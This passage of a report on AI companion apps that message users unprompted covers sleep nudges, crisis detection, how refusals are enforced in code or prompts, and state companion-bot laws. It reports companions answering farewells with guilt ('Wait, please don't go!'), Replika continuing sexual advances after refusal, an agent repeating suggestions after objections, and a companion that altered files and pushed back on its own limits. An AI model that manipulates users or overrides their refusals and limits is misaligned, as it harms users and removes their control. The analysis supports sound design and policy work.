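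A company that chooses its companion's wording by user ratings could therefore end up with a bot that writes "You deserve this time for yourself" every night, even as its users sleep less. This extrapolates from experiments about quarrels to messages about bedtime, but the incentive would be similar.

A companion can be honest without blaming anyone. In their other experiment, with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues varied both whether the AI affirmed the user and whether it wrote in a human-like or machine-like style. Affirmation had its effects in both styles. This suggests that the affirmation caused the harm, rather than a friendly manner, so a designer could remove the affirmation without making the companion less friendly.

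Suppose a user answers a late-night message with "I only need four hours anyway." Replying "You know your body best!" would endorse a claim that is probably false, and replying "That's just an excuse" would attack the person. A better answer would be "A few people do well on four hours, but most don't. How have your afternoons been this week?" The user may still dislike hearing this, and no wording can guarantee that an unwelcome fact won't feel like criticism.

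### When the data suggests danger

If someone has told the companion that they don't want to live, and then stops leaving home and is awake for most of three nights, the concern is much more serious than lost sleep. A message suggesting that their mind is trying to unwind would be badly wrong, however gentle it sounded.

Sensor data alone is still a poor basis for declaring an emergency. Imagine a detector that catches 90% of emergencies and wrongly flags only 5% of ordinary nights, which is far better than the mood predictions described earlier. If one night in 1,000 is an emergency, then over 10,000 nights:

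real alarms = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alarms = 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

Fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real, so calling an ambulance or a relative each time would frighten many people, and some would turn off the companion before they needed it. Asking the person would do much less harm.

The question should be direct. For example, the companion could write, "On Tuesday you told me you didn't want to be alive, and your phone has been in use for most of the last three nights. Are you thinking about suicide?" This gives the reasons for asking, blames nobody and doesn't disguise a serious question as a casual check-in. If the person says yes or answers unclearly, the companion should give them a crisis line number, tell them to call emergency services if they are in immediate danger, and encourage them to contact someone they trust. It shouldn't try to manage the crisis itself with a breathing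 exercise. The people Purohit and Heuer interviewed found chatbots useful for mild to moderate distress but inadequate for suicidal thoughts and trauma.

Silence is harder to interpret, because someone who doesn't answer at 3 a.m. is most likely asleep. During setup, the companion could ask whether the user wants it to alert someone, such as a sister, and under what circumstances. Without that agreement, an unanswered message and a few nights of phone data would not justify telling the family.

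## What makes a message easy to decline

People seldom refuse a message explicitly. Students who used the planning chatbot PITCH ignored its messages about ten times as often as they turned down its suggestions. The reasons for a refusal can also range from being busy brushing one's teeth to wanting to delete the account. A companion that responds to every refusal in the same way will give up too soon with some people and keep writing to others who wanted it to stop.

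### Five ways of saying no

| Refusal | What the companion should do | For how long | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a message | Send no follow-up, and wait longer before the next message | At least a day, and longer each time | The user, if a log shows that the silence counted |
| "Not now" | Hold every unprompted message | As long as the user chose, such as until tomorrow | The user, with a clock |
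| "Not about this" | Drop the topic and turn off any trigger tied to it | Until the user lifts the rule | The user in part, and a tester who tries related topics |
| "Never write first" | Send no unprompted messages, and stop collecting data that only served to time them | Until the user changes the setting | The user for the messages, an outside auditor for the data |
| Leaving for good | Stop the messages and the charges, and delete the data | Permanently | The user for messages and charges, an auditor for the deletion |

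These responses are proposals, and the durations are debatable. "Not about this" is the hardest to carry out because topics have no clear boundaries. If somebody asks a companion to stop mentioning their sleep, it's unclear whether a message about tomorrow's early gym class breaks the rule. The companion would also need to turn off the midnight trigger, or the person will still get a message at 1:30 a.m. that asks about their day instead of their sleep.

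The rule "never write first" is much easier to define, and a single unprompted message proves a breach. The companion can still answer when the user writes, but it shouldn't ask them to reconsider the rule then. The company can still email payment notices in its own name, not the companion's.

### Limits in code and limits in prompts

Whether a refusal has any effect depends on parts of the program that users never see. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) looked for these parts in twelve open-source projects, whose code is public. Four were companions, four were assistants, one was both, and three were components, such as a memory that other programs can use. The researchers chose the twelve from 93 eligible projects they had found through social media and searches of GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

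They read the code and the prompts but did not run any of the programs, so their findings describe what each program is set up to do. A bug or a later version could make it behave differently. Commercial companions, whose code is private, may also work differently.

Feng and colleagues distinguish between limits that code enforces and limits that exist only as instructions in the model's prompt. The assistant Sentient enforces quiet hours in code, so the program holds back any notification its model proposes during those hours, such as one at 3 a.m. Another assistant, GAIA, has an instruction in its prompt not to repeat an offer that the user has declined. This limit works only as long as the model follows the instruction.

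A third program, dylan-heartbeat, sends messages by default. It is an add-on that runs a companion's model after the user has been silent for a set time. To stay quiet, the model has to output an explicit no-action marker, and the program normally pushes any other output to the user's phone. If the model writes "I'll let her sleep" instead of the marker, that sentence could arrive on the user's phone at 3 a.m. It would be safer to send a message only when the model outputs an explicit send command, because the user would then receive nothing if the model omitted it.

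An unwanted message looks the same to the user in all three cases, but the cause differs. In Sentient, the developer's checks did not cover the situation. In GAIA, the model did not follow its instructions. In dylan-heartbeat, the program may have worked as its developer intended.

Instructed limits matter less as models get better at following instructions, but a heartbeat gives a model a great many chances to slip. Suppose one wakes the model every hour, and the model obeys a rule against writing at night 99.9% of the time. With eight hours a night for a year:

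expected breaches = 8 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 3

Three messages in the middle of the night might be tolerable from an assistant, but they would be much worse from a companion the user had told never to write first.

Limits enforced in code have weaknesses too. For example, quiet hours set to the wrong time zone will let messages through at 4 a.m. to someone on holiday. The code enforces only the condition the developer wrote, which may not be the one the user had in mind.

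### What a refusal turns into

The same "no" can have quite different consequences, as four of the programs show.

| Program | What happens after a refusal | What makes it hold |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O, a companion | The next invitation to play a mini-game waits longer | Code |
| Leon, an assistant | Similar suggestions become rarer, with longer waits between them | Code, once a model has judged that the reply was a refusal |
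| GAIA, an assistant | The prompt asks the model not to repeat the offer | The model's compliance |
| Miru, a companion | The user's response goes into a record of the relationship | Nothing that limits contact directly |

N.E.K.O's cooldown is simple and temporary. It applies only to game invitations, although the program also pauses contact after the user says goodbye. Leon turns a refusal into a lasting rule, so users don't have to repeat themselves. But a model first has to interpret the reply, and Feng and colleagues point out that it could mistake "maybe later" for a refusal or fail to recognize it as one. Someone who was only busy might permanently lose a useful suggestion.

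Miru's record is the most troubling of the four. The program enforces one check before it delivers a message, on whether the user has been active recently. But its prompt describes silence as a possible sign of restraint and a long absence as a possible sign of coldness, and its memory stores a running account of how the user has responded to earlier messages. Feng and colleagues found no code that shows this account to the user. A student who turned down three chats during exam week could be recorded as distant, and the companion's manner might change in ways they couldn't trace. A dated entry such as "declined a chat on 3 May" would record the refusal without interpreting it.

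Companions and assistants differ more consistently in their reasons for messaging users than in how they enforce limits. Miru and N.E.K.O, both companions, enforce some limits that GAIA, an assistant, only states in its prompt.

### Refusing something that feels like someone

GAIA acts on its own only for explicit reminders and tasks it is tracking. Sentient uses a model to judge whether a suggestion is useful enough to send. But Miru can send a light greeting just because there has been a long silence. Feng and colleagues argue that this changes what it means to decline. A person can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but a "thinking of you" message isn't offered as help, so the person can only reject the sender. Declining it may therefore feel more like rebuffing someone than switching off a feature.

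This is an argument, not a measurement, but their interviews make it more plausible. They interviewed ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified their own companions. Nine described the companion as a romantic partner. One woman had set up the timer that woke her companion, and it then looked up a school she had once said she regretted not attending. This moved her. Waking the companion "was programmed", she said, but she felt it had decided for itself what to do next.

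If knowing exactly how the timer works doesn't remove that feeling, a label saying "this is an AI" probably won't make a message much easier to decline. However, the study's participants were already in these relationships and were recruited through one social media platform, and the study did not measure how they felt about declining a message. Someone who downloaded an app last week may dismiss the greeting easily.

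The interviews also show how people come to set limits. One woman restricted her companion to read-only access only after it had changed files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. Another mostly relied on an understanding that the companion would consult her before sharing things about her, which is in effect an instructed limit. A third deleted much of her own system prompt, the standing instructions for the model, after the companion complained that it was too controlling. Because a companion can argue against its limits, there is good reason to put the important ones where it cannot change them.

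Declining can be easier outside the conversation. A "Not tonight" button on the notification sends the refusal to the program, so the user doesn't have to say no to a character that might sound disappointed. The companion should also accept typed refusals, which some people will prefer. The program could then confirm the refusal with a fixed sentence, such as "Check-ins are off until 8 a.m.", so the user knows it has changed a setting.

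### What happens when people push back

In reviews of Replika, some users reported that the chatbot made uninvited sexual advances and continued after they said no. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-Induced Sexual Harassment*, searched 35,105 negative reviews of the app for reports of sexual harassment by the chatbot and found 800 relevant cases.

The 800 cases are 2.3% of the negative reviews, so they don't show how common the problem is among users. The sample leaves out satisfied users and people who deleted the app without leaving a review. The complaints are about what the chatbot wrote, not specifically about unprompted messages. But they show that refusing within a chat can completely fail to stop the chatbot, and a companion that writes first would create more occasions for this to happen.

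Leaving can also be difficult. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit, companion apps answered 37% of farewells with an emotional tactic. In November 2025, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026, *Playing Games with My Heart*) told the companions in five popular apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika asked what was making them want to cancel, and Linky asked, "Why would you do that?"

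These are single replies, so they don't show how often each app responds this way. In the rest of the study, which was more systematic, the researchers recorded themselves signing up, exploring each app, subscribing and cancelling, and then marked every dark pattern they saw. They defined a dark pattern as an interface that shapes people's choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended it. They counted 87 cases involving information, 100 involving choices and 89 of other kinds.

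More than half of the cases involving choices gave one option an unfair visual advantage, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X". Several patterns bear directly on unprompted messages:

- All five apps had default settings that cost users time, money or privacy, and the examples include notifications that were on from the start.
- Linky and Paradot paid users in virtual currency for turning notifications on.
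- Linky sent large numbers of unsolicited messages and did not make clear which came from people and which from AI characters.
- Four of the apps were unclear about how to cancel a subscription.

When people are rewarded for allowing notifications, their permission is poor evidence that they want the messages. The counts of dark patterns depend on judgement, since the annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a message was ordinary marketing or a dark pattern. The counts also cover a new user's first encounters with each app, so they may miss patterns that appear only after months of use.

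An agent can keep pressing a suggestion after the user declines, even if no one is trying to exploit the user. In *Graphing the Everyday*, 16 people talked to a voice agent in a laboratory about their routines so that it could find time for a walk. When some of them objected to its suggestions, it repeated itself. One participant "told it many times I don't need help from it", but it kept proposing a time. It asked another participant the same question roughly three times, even though they had already described a fixed schedule.

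The agent's language was fluent, but its program moved through set stages towards a goal that did not change when someone objected. Of the 221 remarks the researchers coded, 12 described the looping this caused. That figure counts remarks rather than people, and the participants had come to the laboratory expecting a conversation. The case is still a useful warning about limits in code, because the rigid part of the program kept the agent asking.

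Sometimes people simply want a way to pause the messages. *SmartWalkCoach* (Zhang, Purwanto and colleagues, 2026) tested a walking companion on 12 people. The companion treated a drop in pace as a sign of tiredness and offered encouragement, so many of them got a cheerful message while waiting to cross a road. Three asked for a button to snooze notifications or mute them for the trip. The researchers suggest a ten-minute pause button and fewer messages for people who keep ignoring them, but they tested neither.

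### Whether agents remember a refusal

An agent with a good memory might not need buttons, because it could learn from people's reactions when to leave them alone. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well current systems do this. Their benchmark covers 14 preferences about an assistant's behavior, including reply length, when to ask for approval and whether to contact the user unprompted.

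A language model played four users based on anonymised television characters. Each user had 99 sessions with the assistant over four simulated months. The users showed their preferences by reacting to what the assistant did, much as a person might complain about a reminder without saying "never remind me". Each user changed five preferences during that time. The assistant then had to choose the right behaviour in new situations.

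| What the assistant had to go on | Chose the right behaviour | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of the user | 49.6% | 11.2% |
| Raw messages, searched for relevant passages | 49.9% | 15.0% |
| Mem0, a memory program | 50.0% | 14.2% |
| MemOS, another memory program | 50.0% | 10.8% |
| A running file of notes, read in full | 59.2% | 25.4% |
| The correct preference, stated outright | 99.0% | 98.3% |

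The scores are averages over four language models, and choosing at random would score 45.2% in the first column. Three of the four memory systems therefore did no better than having no memory. The scores also combine all 14 preferences, so performance on unprompted contact alone could be better or worse.

An assistant can store a user's refusal and still fail to use it later. In one case, a simulated user objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant at work. All four memory systems stored the objection, but when the next occasion arose, only the file of notes gave it to the model, and the assistant sent nothing. The other three systems retrieved the earlier reminder or similar events without the objection, and the assistant wrote again.

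Without memory, all four models chose to make contact in 82% to 88% of the tests on that preference. A system that loses track of a refusal will therefore probably send another message.

When users wanted one thing at work and another in private life, the assistant with the file of notes applied a preference from one setting to both in 27% of cases, compared with 6% when it had no memory. A companion might therefore stop writing in the evening after a user asked it not to write during working hours, or start writing during working hours after a user allowed it to write in the evening.

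The last row of the table is the most useful for designers because it shows that models almost always chose the right behaviour when they could read the correct preference. The main obstacle was therefore getting the user's refusal to the model at the right moment. A program can do that by saving "no messages at work" as a setting and giving it to the model every time, instead of relying on a search to find it.

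But models that chose the correct behavior did not always carry it out. Those that had chosen to be terse, for example, often still wrote too much. On the five hardest settings, a judging model rated only 60% of the correctly chosen responses as following the preference well, compared with 95% on the others. None of the five concerned unprompted contact, but the gap is another reason to have the program enforce "never write first", which it can do without calling the model.

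These results come from simulated users and task assistants. Real people may express themselves more clearly than the simulation allowed, or much less so.

### A specification

The following eight requirements would make a sensor-triggered companion easier to refuse. Some have evidence behind them, while others rest mainly on argument.

| Requirement | In practice | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
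| Off by default | The companion writes first only after the user turns this on, with no reward for doing so | Argument: a setting that nobody chose isn't consent |
| Reason shown | Each message gives its trigger and who set it | Mixed evidence: explanations made Time2Stop's interruptions more acceptable, but some users disliked them |
| One-tap snooze | The notification has a "Not tonight" button, with "Stop these" beside it | Evidence of demand: three of 12 walkers and one of the five students in the phone-sensing pilot asked for such a control |
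| Silence counted as no | An unanswered message never leads to a follow-up | Partial evidence: people ignore far more often than they refuse, but what their silence means is a matter of argument |
| Growing cooldown | Each unanswered message in a row lengthens the wait | Argument: ComPeer's testers tired of frequent messages, but that doesn't show that lengthening the wait is the best remedy |
| No guilt in the reply | The program confirms a refusal in fixed, neutral words | Experimental evidence: in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, emotional farewells prolonged chats and made people feel manipulated |
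| Limits in code | The program blocks messages that break a rule, whatever the model writes | Indirect evidence: Li and colleagues show that agents lose track of preferences, and Feng and colleagues that some limits exist only in prompts |
| Visible log | The user can see every message sent or held back, the reason, and the rules now in force | Mostly argument, with a little laboratory evidence |

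A snooze button needs a button next to it that stops the messages altogether. If "Not tonight" is the only way to refuse, people who want the messages to end have to keep postponing them, and the company can count each postponement as continued interest.

A growing cooldown could double the wait after each unanswered message:

wait after the nth unanswered message in a row = 2ⁿ⁻¹ days

Under the doubling rule, someone who never answers would get five messages in a month, on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the next on day 32. ComPeer's three-hour pause, by itself, would allow up to eight a day. Meta's test rules were stricter than either, because they allowed no more messages after one went unanswered. Meta's rule may be better for a greeting with no purpose beyond contact, while the doubling rule suits messages the user asked for, such as a bedtime reminder.

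A reply shouldn't automatically reset the wait, because the user may be asking for the messages to stop. The wait could go back to one day when the user starts a conversation or says the messages are welcome.

Counting silence as a no creates a problem for bedtime messages. The ideal response to a message at 1:30 a.m. is to put the phone down and fall asleep, which looks the same as ignoring the message. The doubling rule would therefore gradually phase out a message that was working. The companion could use the phone's sensors to check whether the screen went dark, but the screen also goes dark when someone switches the phone off in annoyance. It would be better to ask the next time the user opens the app, "Do you want to keep the late-night messages?" This adds one question to a conversation that the user started. If they never answer, the companion should keep lengthening the wait between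 messages, because losing a few useful reminders is usually less harmful than repeatedly sending them to someone who doesn't want them.

If code confirms each refusal with fixed wording, the model cannot add guilt to the confirmation. When the user later writes to the companion, the model could still mention how quiet the evening was without them, so its prompt should forbid that too. This part of the requirement has to rely on the prompt, so the developer would need to test it with many different refusals and farewells.

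The log lets users check the rest. An entry might read "Tuesday, 1:32 a.m.: message held back because you chose 'Not tonight'." The participants in *Graphing the Everyday* looked through diagrams of what the voice agent had recorded about them and found errors they hadn't noticed while speaking, which suggests that people can use such records. But researchers were sitting beside them and asking them to look. *Graphing the Everyday* concludes that everyday users shouldn't have to manage an agent's memory, and recommends short summaries in plain language. Even if people rarely opened the log, it would still be useful when someone wanted to know why a message arrived after they had said no.

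Feng and colleagues propose a narrower kind of visibility, which they call protective. Users need not see everything a companion writes for itself, such as a diary, but they should always be able to inspect and correct its records about them and any action that affects the outside world. This rule would cover notes on how the user responds to being contacted, as well as deletions, which are not always immediate. Leon, for instance, first marks a memory as deleted and removes it permanently only after a retention period. The user's log should give the date of the final removal, but only someone with access to the company's servers can confirm it.

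## What the law requires

Most laws on companion chatbots concern conversations already under way. They require companies to disclose that the bot is an AI and to respond properly when a user mentions suicide. Fewer laws restrict a bot's ability to start a conversation, and those that do are mainly meant to protect children.

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion bots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

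### New York's two laws

New York's first companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, defines AI companions partly by unprompted contact. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an AI companion simulates a human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these with "and", so a bot probably has to do all three to be covered.

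Article 47 doesn't ban companions from asking about users' feelings, but a company whose bot does so has to tell users that it isn't human and have a protocol for suicidal users. This gives companies an odd incentive to avoid such questions, because a companion that wrote "TikTok has been open for two hours" and never asked about feelings might escape both duties.

Article 48, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans unprompted questions about emotions for some users. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) lists such questions, along with unprompted remarks about the user's emotions, among 12 "unsafe" features that a company may offer only to people it has established are adults. The ban therefore also covers adults whose age the company hasn't checked, and their own word that they are over 18 is generally not enough.

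Article 48, the new law, also covers more products than Article 47. Article 47 exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, which may include assistants such as Muse and OpenAI's dots. Article 48 exempts such systems only if they cannot respond on other topics, so it does not exempt general assistants.

Another of the 12 features is using information about a user's health, wellbeing or personal life that the company acquired from them more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. For protected users, that would rule out ComPeer's next-day follow-ups. It could also rule out a message like "You wanted to be asleep by midnight" if the user set that goal last month.

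It is less clear how Article 48 applies to phone data. A log of app use may or may not count as information "acquired from the user". The ban also covers what happens "during" an interaction, so a company could argue that an unanswered message is not an interaction. That argument seems weak, since it would let a bot ask a child anything as long as the child didn't reply.

### Washington, California and Colorado

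Washington's law focuses more on a message's purpose. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know that a user is a minor or direct their bot at minors. One such technique is "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship". "Come and talk to me, it's been a while" would probably break this rule, but "It's 1:30, time to sleep" probably wouldn't.

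California's SB 243 has no comparable restriction, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out. It even requires one kind of unprompted message, a reminder every three hours for known minors to take a break.

California's newer statute, Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. It has the clearest rule on unprompted contact of any law discussed here. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must turn off push notifications for children by default, and only a parent can turn them on. They stay off if no parent's account is linked to the child's. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the bot from suggesting that a child needs to return frequently, or from encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

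A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply these protections to everyone. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that phone operating systems will pass a user's age bracket to apps, so a companion will often have it without asking for identification. They also think the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because the definition depends on what a bot can do, not on how the company markets it.

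The statute doesn't define push notifications, so it is unclear whether the default would block ordinary text messages, which OpenAI has been testing for dots. There also appears to be a timing gap, because Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for minors from 1 January 2027, but most of their replacements apply only from 1 July.

Colorado's law is less relevant to unprompted messages than it first appeared. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* would have barred companies from giving minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" to increase engagement. The official summary of the signed act, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, describes a ban on points or rewards that encourage minors to engage. That rule probably doesn't cover an affectionate message, even if the message feels like a reward. Two companion apps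 gave users virtual currency for turning on notifications, and doing this with minors seems more likely to break the rule.

| Law | In force from | Who is protected | Effect on a message the bot sends first | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | All users | No restriction | Attorney general |
| New York, Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | Minors and people of unchecked age | No unprompted questions or remarks about emotions | Attorney general, for up to $25,000 per violation |
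| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Known minors, and minors using bots directed at them | No prompts to return for emotional support or companionship | Attorney general and private individuals |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for known minors until 2027 | No restriction | People injured by a violation |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Children and people of unknown age | Push notifications off by default | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |
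| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | 1 January 2027 | Known minors, for the rule on rewards | Probably no restriction unless it offers a reward | Attorney general |

The right to sue is limited. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* describes a private right of action, but Washington's consumer protection act requires an injury to business or property, so a family whose child only lost sleep might have no claim. Under Adam's Law, a child can sue over emotional harm only if it amounts to serious emotional distress.

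### Permission to use the phone's data

Other laws govern the phone data that prompts an AI companion to start a conversation. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using someone's location or app records. The ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before an app reads information from a phone, unless that information is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested.

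The GDPR has stricter conditions for health data, and a companion would usually need explicit consent to use it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information can be sensitive even if it reveals a protected fact only indirectly. A companion that infers insomnia or low mood from screen time is therefore probably handling health data, even when the inference is wrong. Users must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

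American privacy protection varies by state. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which is separate from its chatbot statute, covers health information that a company infers from other data. It requires consent unless the company needs the information for something the person requested. Virginia requires consent to use precise location data, while California gives people the right to limit its use. New York's legislature passed a health privacy bill, but Governor Hochul vetoed it in December 2025, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*.

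From July 2027, Adam's Law will also allow a company to use a child's personal information gathered through the companion only for purposes such as safety or providing a service the child requested. A company would find it hard to justify using a child's scrolling data to time check-ins that the child never asked for.

Apple and Google also have their own rules. iPhones and recent Android phones ask users before an app can send notifications, and Android users must separately allow an app to read their usage records. Apple's screen-time tools let an approved app respond when use passes a limit, without giving it the full usage record. Apple's app review guidelines also forbid apps from requiring push notifications to work. These controls let people block notifications, but they don't stop a company from sending too many to someone who has allowed them.

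### Rules against manipulation

The ban on manipulation in the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it doesn't list tiredness or loneliness.

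This threshold is high. A message that makes someone feel guilty and keeps them chatting for ten more minutes probably wouldn't meet it. A company would be at much greater legal risk if it used such messages every night until a user was badly short of sleep or deep in debt from buying upgrades.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes this scrutiny as an influence on later bills. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings. It can still act against unfair or deceptive practices towards adults, so it could bring a case against a company that promised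 quiet hours and then ignored them.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and forbid services from obstructing people who want to leave. Like most of the American laws, it focuses on conversations that have already begun. The final rules may differ.

### The late-night message to an adult

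Suppose a 34-year-old in New York has proved their age, allowed notifications and let an AI companion read their app use. At 1:30 one morning in February 2027, after they have scrolled for two hours, the companion asks how they are feeling. The message is lawful if the company meets Article 47's rules on disclosure and suicide.

A companion bot could lawfully send an adult a message every hour through the night. None of the state companion laws in the table sets quiet hours for adults, requires a minimum gap between messages or makes a bot stop after the user ignores it. A message such as "I've been waiting for you" would also be hard to challenge unless it was part of a wider deception.

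If the same person hadn't proved their age, Article 48 would forbid the question about feelings. In California, from July 2027, an adult whose age is unknown would get no push notifications from the companion. Adults who prove their age can therefore lose a protection they might have preferred to keep.

In the EU, the adult would also have to consent to the use of the data, probably explicitly if the companion was inferring their mood. That consent wouldn't limit the number of messages unless the company had written a limit into it.

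### The same message to a 15-year-old

In New York, the message from Zhang and colleagues' prototype would be unlawful because it contains an unprompted question about emotions ("How are you feeling right now?") and an unprompted remark about them ("maybe your mind is trying to unwind?"). A company might be able to send "It's 1:30 a.m. and Instagram has been open for two hours", which mentions no emotions and uses only recent information.

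From July 2027, whether a message is lawful in California will depend mainly on whether a parent has turned notifications on. If so, the factual message would probably be lawful, but the company would have to avoid messages that encourage emotional reliance, such as "I'm always here when you can't sleep".

Washington's rule would probably forbid a check-in that invites the teenager to talk about their feelings, since that is a prompt to return for emotional support. But the rule applies only if the company knows the user is a minor or directs its bot at minors, so a 15-year-old who had passed as an adult on a general app might not be protected. In Colorado, the company could probably send the message as long as it didn't offer points for a reply.

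European countries differ on the age at which a child can consent to data use without a parent. The GDPR sets it at 16 but lets each country lower it as far as 13.

### The case against stricter rules

The most serious objection to these laws is that they can block help a young person wants. If a 17-year-old in California asked a companion for a bedtime reminder but had no parent willing to link an account, the companion couldn't send it as a push notification, even though the teenager had chosen the goal and the time.

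Adam's Law restricts companion chatbots, not every app, so the teenager can still use an alarm or the phone's own screen-time limits. Timed health support also has small average benefits, and no study cited here shows that a companion's late-night check-ins help minors. These points only partly answer the objection, and the law could still let older teenagers turn on plain reminders themselves without allowing emotional messages.

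More worryingly, New York's 12-hour rule could stop a companion from following up on signs that a child is suicidal. If a 15-year-old said on Tuesday that they didn't want to be alive, a companion that referred to this on Friday would be using mental health information more than 12 hours old. Asking unprompted whether they were thinking about suicide might also break the rule on emotional questions. Article 48 preserves Article 47's requirement for a suicide protocol, but it has no explicit safety exception to either ban. Adam's Law handles this better, because its limit on memory doesn't apply to information needed for a child's safety. New York's attorney general can issue regulations and should clarify whether companions may follow up in such cases.

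Vague terms are another problem. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". "Did you sleep badly?" could be a question about health, emotions or neither. A company facing $25,000 per violation may decide not to ask anything. Regulations with worked examples would help, but California's default is easier to follow because a company can check whether notifications are on without interpreting any messages.

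Companies also complain that they have too little time to comply. New York's law takes effect 65 days after Hochul signed it. In Colorado, the US Chamber of Commerce asks for at least 12 months after the state publishes its final rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). That request is fair for new audits or elaborate age checks, but companies shouldn't need a year to turn off unprompted messages to children while they work out the details.

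The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed an earlier version of Adam's Law unless legislators amended it, but *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law. The law's main rule on unprompted contact would also be reasonable for adults if it were changed so that the messages were off by default and adults could turn them on themselves.
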